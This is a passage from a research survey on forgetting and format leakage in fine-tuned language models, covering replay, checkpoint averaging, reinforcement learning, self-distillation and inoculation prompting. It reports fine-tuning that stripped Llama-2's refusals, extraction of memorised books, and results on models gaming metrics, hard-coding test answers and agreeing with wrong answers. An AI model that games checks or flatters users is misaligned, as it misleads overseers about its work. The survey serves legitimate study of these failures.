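Harmon and colleagues describe this as low to moderate forgetting. The 7B code model's average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of questions it newly failed was more than five times as large. The mathematics model newly failed 20.0% of liberal arts questions and 14.4% of science and technology questions.

The prompts for these tests included solved examples that showed the models how to answer. When Harmon and colleagues used a chat prompt without examples instead, the domain-trained models appeared to have forgotten much more, mainly because they produced code that made their answers hard to find. For example, a code model might respond to a question about a US president and then write a program, often with possible answers inside it.

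This is evidence from outside Ganguli's experiments of domain leakage in extensively trained models, although the paper does not report how often it happened. The tests with solved examples would have missed this leakage, so it is also an example of the opposite error. However, the chat prompt was an unusual test for these models because they had not yet gone through instruction tuning.

Question-by-question scoring does not separate format errors from lost knowledge either. Two models trained on solutions to programming problems, Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B and 14B, newly failed 17.7% and 14.9% of questions after correction for guessing. They often put their answers inside Python code, so some of these failures may depend on how the scoring program searched for an answer. To check, a tester would need to record both the strict and lenient results for every question before and after training.

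### Does fast recovery prove that knowledge survived?

A model that gives a wrong answer in the right format may still have the knowledge it needs. It may have activated the wrong skill, which can look like lost knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was still there by retraining models on a little more data.

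In their first experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes over ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient assistant, it refused none of the test requests. The researchers then trained it for ten passes on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model had written, and it refused about 99% of the test requests.

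Zheng and colleagues consider it implausible that ten examples could erase what the model had learned from extensive safety training. That is reasonable, but the fast recovery does not prove it. Refusing is a simple behaviour because much the same short reply fits every harmful request, so ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. A useful control would give the same ten examples to a similar model that had never learned to refuse. If that model also reached 99%, the recovery would not be evidence that the earlier training had survived. Python's partial recovery during JavaScript training is similarly ambiguous, since the new phase may have retaught what the two languages share.

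Zheng and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by testing facts that the model could not have relearned. They invented people with random birthdays, universities, employers and other details, and trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and later about 20,000 new ones. In the first 150 steps of this last phase, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

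To measure what remained, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout the last phase, retrained each on questions about half of the original material, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, and one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Even so, the models answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly when retraining began within the first 150 steps of the phase, and 96% when it began at the end. The recovery test was also harder than the earlier accuracy test, because it required the whole answer to match rather than only the first token.

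This is strong evidence that almost all the facts had survived. It also exposes a weakness in Chen and colleagues' definition of essential forgetting, which counts any answer with the right form but the wrong content. The old and new questions had the same form, so most of the wrong answers were presumably well-formed dates and names. These would count as essential forgetting even though the knowledge was still in the model, and a lenient score would not have detected that knowledge either.

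The model had learned these facts very thoroughly, and facts it had seen only a few times might have been easier to erase. The sudden drop also depended on the size of the new task, and there was little forgetting when each task added only 20 or 200 new people.

### Old text in later models

Researchers can also test whether a model reproduces passages from its original training data, because a long exact match is very unlikely to be a guess. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) used this test on CodeGen, a family of models trained first on the Pile, a large and mostly English collection, then on several programming languages, and finally only on Python.

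The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model size | After the Pile | After several programming languages | After Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 29.5% | 24.8% | 14.9% |
| 2B | 57.5% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| 6B | 70.8% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| 16B | 77.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% |

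The test used only passages that occurred at least five times in the Pile and that another model had already reproduced, so these percentages don't apply to the training text as a whole. Models in the GPT-2 family, which never trained on the Pile, reproduced at most 1.8% of the passages. The 2B model reproduced 20.2% after two code phases, which is good evidence that it had retained some of the old text. However, the later phases may have refreshed part of that text, since the Pile also contains code and the later datasets may repeat some of its passages, such as licence notices.

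The three larger models reproduced more passages at first but kept between 25% and 35% of them, while the smallest kept about half. GPT-Code-Clippy, a 125-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, reproduced none of the passages, although the model it started from had reproduced 17.2%.

The test probably underestimates how much the model retained, because a passage counts as a failure if a single token differs or if the output switches to code halfway through. The test also cannot show whether the failed passages were lost or only harder to elicit.

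More recent work suggests that a model can retain text that it rarely produces in response to ordinary prompts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the models could then reproduce passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Some passages were longer than 460 words. None of these books were in the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have relearned them.

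For Llama-3.1-405B, the researchers measured the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words across many samples, and compared it at three stages of training. The base model reached 92.0%. After instruction tuning, the share was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Short matches that occur by chance cannot explain an increase this large.

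In a control experiment with one test novel, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned other models on computer-generated stories, and this recovered very little of the book. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with what the model saw in pretraining. The computer-generated stories may also have differed from the novels in style, so overlap might not be the only reason. In either case, practice at the task was not enough to recover the text.

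## Training methods that reduce leakage

A developer can try to prevent leakage by changing the training data, the weights, the source of the answers or the prompts paired with them. Most tests of these methods measure only accuracy on earlier tasks, and few count leaked formats.

### Replay and checkpoint averaging

Replay mixes examples from earlier training phases into the new one. If a law phase includes earlier mathematics problems, for example, training also penalises the model for answering them with legal labels.

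Checkpoint averaging needs no old data. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, keep the weights from the end of the previous phase, θ_o, and at regular intervals replace the current weights θ with a mixture:

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_o + (1-\beta)\,\theta$$

Training then continues from the mixture. They usually set β to 0.5 and varied how often they averaged. The table shows their results for three models trained on mathematics and then on law, as percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

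| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law phase | 42 | 38 | 60 |
| After law, no countermeasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One average, at the end | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Two averages | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Four averages | 46 | 31 | 35 |
| Replay, 10% mathematics | 49 | 33 | 51 |

The zeros look like format failures, because the legal tasks require labels, not worked solutions. All three models had also scored zero before the mathematics phase, which suggests that the test depends heavily on how a model presents its answer. Kleiman and colleagues report only accuracy, so this explanation is a guess.

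Replay and averaging can both hinder new learning. On a test about clauses in terms of service, Llama 2 scored 86% after ordinary law training but only 13%, its score before any fine-tuning, with either replay or four averages. In another experiment, Pythia trained on code after mathematics. A single average at the end preserved most of its mathematics (33%), but it solved only 6% of the programming problems, against 13% without averaging. With replay it solved none, which Kleiman and colleagues attribute to poor training settings.

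Averaging requires one stored checkpoint and very little computation. Replay requires storage and extra training, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the old data may be unavailable. When it is, a developer can mix in general data instead. Li and colleagues did this with the image model that kept choosing the name of the pictured object. Adding flower pictures with the same kind of classification question barely helped, questions about text in images helped more, and a broad instruction dataset helped most. When that dataset made up half of the training examples, accuracy on the original task fell by only about one percentage point. A larger share brought no further benefit.

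The variety of questions therefore mattered more than the pictures. Answer style diversification applies the same principle to formats. However, Li and colleagues judged the mixtures by accuracy, not by how often the model still chose the object's name. A model trained on mixed data can also keep a habit tied to cues in the prompt, as happened in the experiment with poisonous fish recipes.

### Limits on drift

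Another approach is to penalise movement away from the old weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert^2$$

With learning rate η, each step pulls the weights a fraction ηλ of the way back to θ_o. Averaging after every step with β = ηλ has the same effect, apart from a change in the learning rate, so occasional averaging approximates this penalty with less overhead. A variant called elastic weight consolidation penalises changes more strongly for weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both penalties require keeping the old weights in memory throughout training.

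The distance between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is, on its own, a poor guide to forgetting. After the law phase, Pythia's weights were 91 units from the mathematics checkpoint without a countermeasure and 82 units with replay, but of these two models, only the one with replay could still solve mathematics problems. With four averages, the distance was 24 units, but the model solved slightly fewer problems than with replay.

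Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to limit drift. Li and colleagues trained an image model on five subjects in sequence, from remote sensing to finance. Updating all the weights of its language component at a low rate gave an average final accuracy of about 67%, with or without replay, compared with 28% for an ordinary LoRA baseline without replay. But a low learning rate did not stop their other model from choosing object names, and Ganguli's LoRA models still switched to licence text and Chinese.

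The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning limits how much the model's output probabilities change. Zhao and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on format and found that a stronger penalty only partly prevented the shift to code.

### Training on the model's own outputs

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning limits drift even without a penalty for it, because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task.

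Performance on six general benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning it fell as the model improved on the new task, most sharply after mathematics training. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network, where measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%.

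Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a causal test on the image network, which had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's original probabilities, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

A simple example shows how this might reduce leakage. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in prose 30% of the time, correctly in code 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives 75% prose and 25% code, with a KL divergence from the original model of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on correct code answers alone would give 100% code and a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

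In practice, reinforcement learning does not always preserve such proportions. It made one format dominate in Zhao and colleagues' models, and Chang and colleagues' models learned from it to box answers against instructions. *RL's Razor* measured benchmark scores, not leakage, so it does not show how common such shifts are.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use example answers instead. The model first answers a question x without help. A second copy, the teacher, also sees an example answer c and calculates its own probabilities for each token of the first copy's answer. Training brings the first copy closer to the teacher by reducing

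$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

In practice, reversing the order of the two distributions worked better. *iSDFT* (2026) describes an older method, also called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model rewrites the training answers once before ordinary fine-tuning.

In the tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. Over three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved earlier skills while supervised fine-tuning lost them. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a reasoning model on medical answers that showed no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and cut accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. These results are evidence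 about format, but they don't show whether the shorter format spread to other subjects.

The method took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a three-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the examples in its prompt. It also introduced a new leak, in which the trained model sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although only the teacher had seen a text. Ignoring the first few tokens when calculating the loss largely removed such phrases, but the paper gives no leakage rate.

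Results conflict for SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after training on programming, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the mathematics phase, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% in mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO, but its score fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score was 48.9% before training and 9.9% at the end. With a quickly changing teacher, SDPO's performance collapsed to almost zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

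The number of phases may explain much of the conflict. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming alone, SDPO with a fixed teacher improved six of the eight scores on other subjects. They suggest that SDPO reinforces the teacher's incidental habits, including formatting, at every token, and that these habits accumulate over several phases. They did not separate format errors from wrong content, so the low tool-use score could reflect either. Averaging the weights of the model trained on mathematics with its original weights raised its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%.

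### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, and the developer omits the request after training. Tan and colleagues used this method to reduce unwanted Spanish and capital letters in model outputs. In a direct test on format leakage, half of the mathematics solutions in the training data were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half included an instruction to speak Spanish. The trained model answered general prompts in French and never in Spanish.

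The method needs no extra data, but the developer has to know which trait to name. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several instructions failed to produce the harmful behaviour they described, possibly because the model refused. Formats should be easier to elicit, since most chat models will write in Spanish or capitals on request.

Inoculating every example can also weaken the traits a developer wants to keep. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside 5% of the dataset as examples without the unwanted trait. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation. Two of the traits were forms of writing, capital letters and a poetic style. Accidentally including examples with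 the unwanted trait in the clean set substantially increased leakage.

A user can also type an English instruction and bring the trait back. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They first trained the token to represent the trait while keeping the model's weights fixed. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of clean and unwanted examples, with the token before every unwanted one, and deleted the token before use.

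Models trained on harmful sports or finance advice were tested with eight open-ended questions from outside those tasks. When the prompt contained the English instruction or a close variant, models trained with that instruction gave misaligned answers 17.9% of the time, compared with 1.8% for models trained with the token. Without such a prompt, the two methods leaked about equally in answers about sports and finance, with average danger scores of 0.126 and 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wanted trait, historical background, appeared in 89% of one model's sports answers after training with the token. In OLMo, training with the token produced the trait in only 15% to 49% of answers across the main tasks, compared with about 50% for the English instruction.

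The token also failed on some behaviours. These are the leakage figures for Qwen3.6-27B, where both inoculation methods used some clean examples:

| Unwanted behaviour | No inoculation | English instruction | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Programs that hard-code test answers (%) | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers (%) | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 |
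| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Africa and Holmes use "leakage" to mean that the unwanted behaviour appears in new answers on the training task when the prompt does not ask for it. Their tests do not show whether a trained token would keep Python code out of history essays.

Putting the deleted token back restored the trait, so inoculation had suppressed it without removing it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This result is a correlation based on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

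A prompt instruction such as "do not mention goblins" does not change the model's weights, so the habit can return whenever someone runs the model without the instruction. Removing the reward for creature words, however, changed what later training reinforced.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What researchers measured | What these studies left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay or general data | Old examples or a varied dataset | Accuracy on earlier and new tasks | Leakage rates |
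| Checkpoint averaging | One earlier checkpoint | Accuracy in mathematics, law and code | Whether the gains came from format or knowledge |
| Limits on drift | A low learning rate, LoRA or a penalty | Mostly accuracy and perplexity; solution format in one reinforcement learning test | Leakage rates across many domains |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward | Benchmark scores and KL divergence | How often the reward spreads a format to other domains |
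| Self-distillation | Example answers or feedback, and extra computation | Accuracy and, in one test, answer length | How often the teacher's phrases leak |
| Inoculation prompting | A known trait and an instruction that produces it | Language and capitals in unrelated chat; harmful behaviours | Leaked source code and subject vocabulary |
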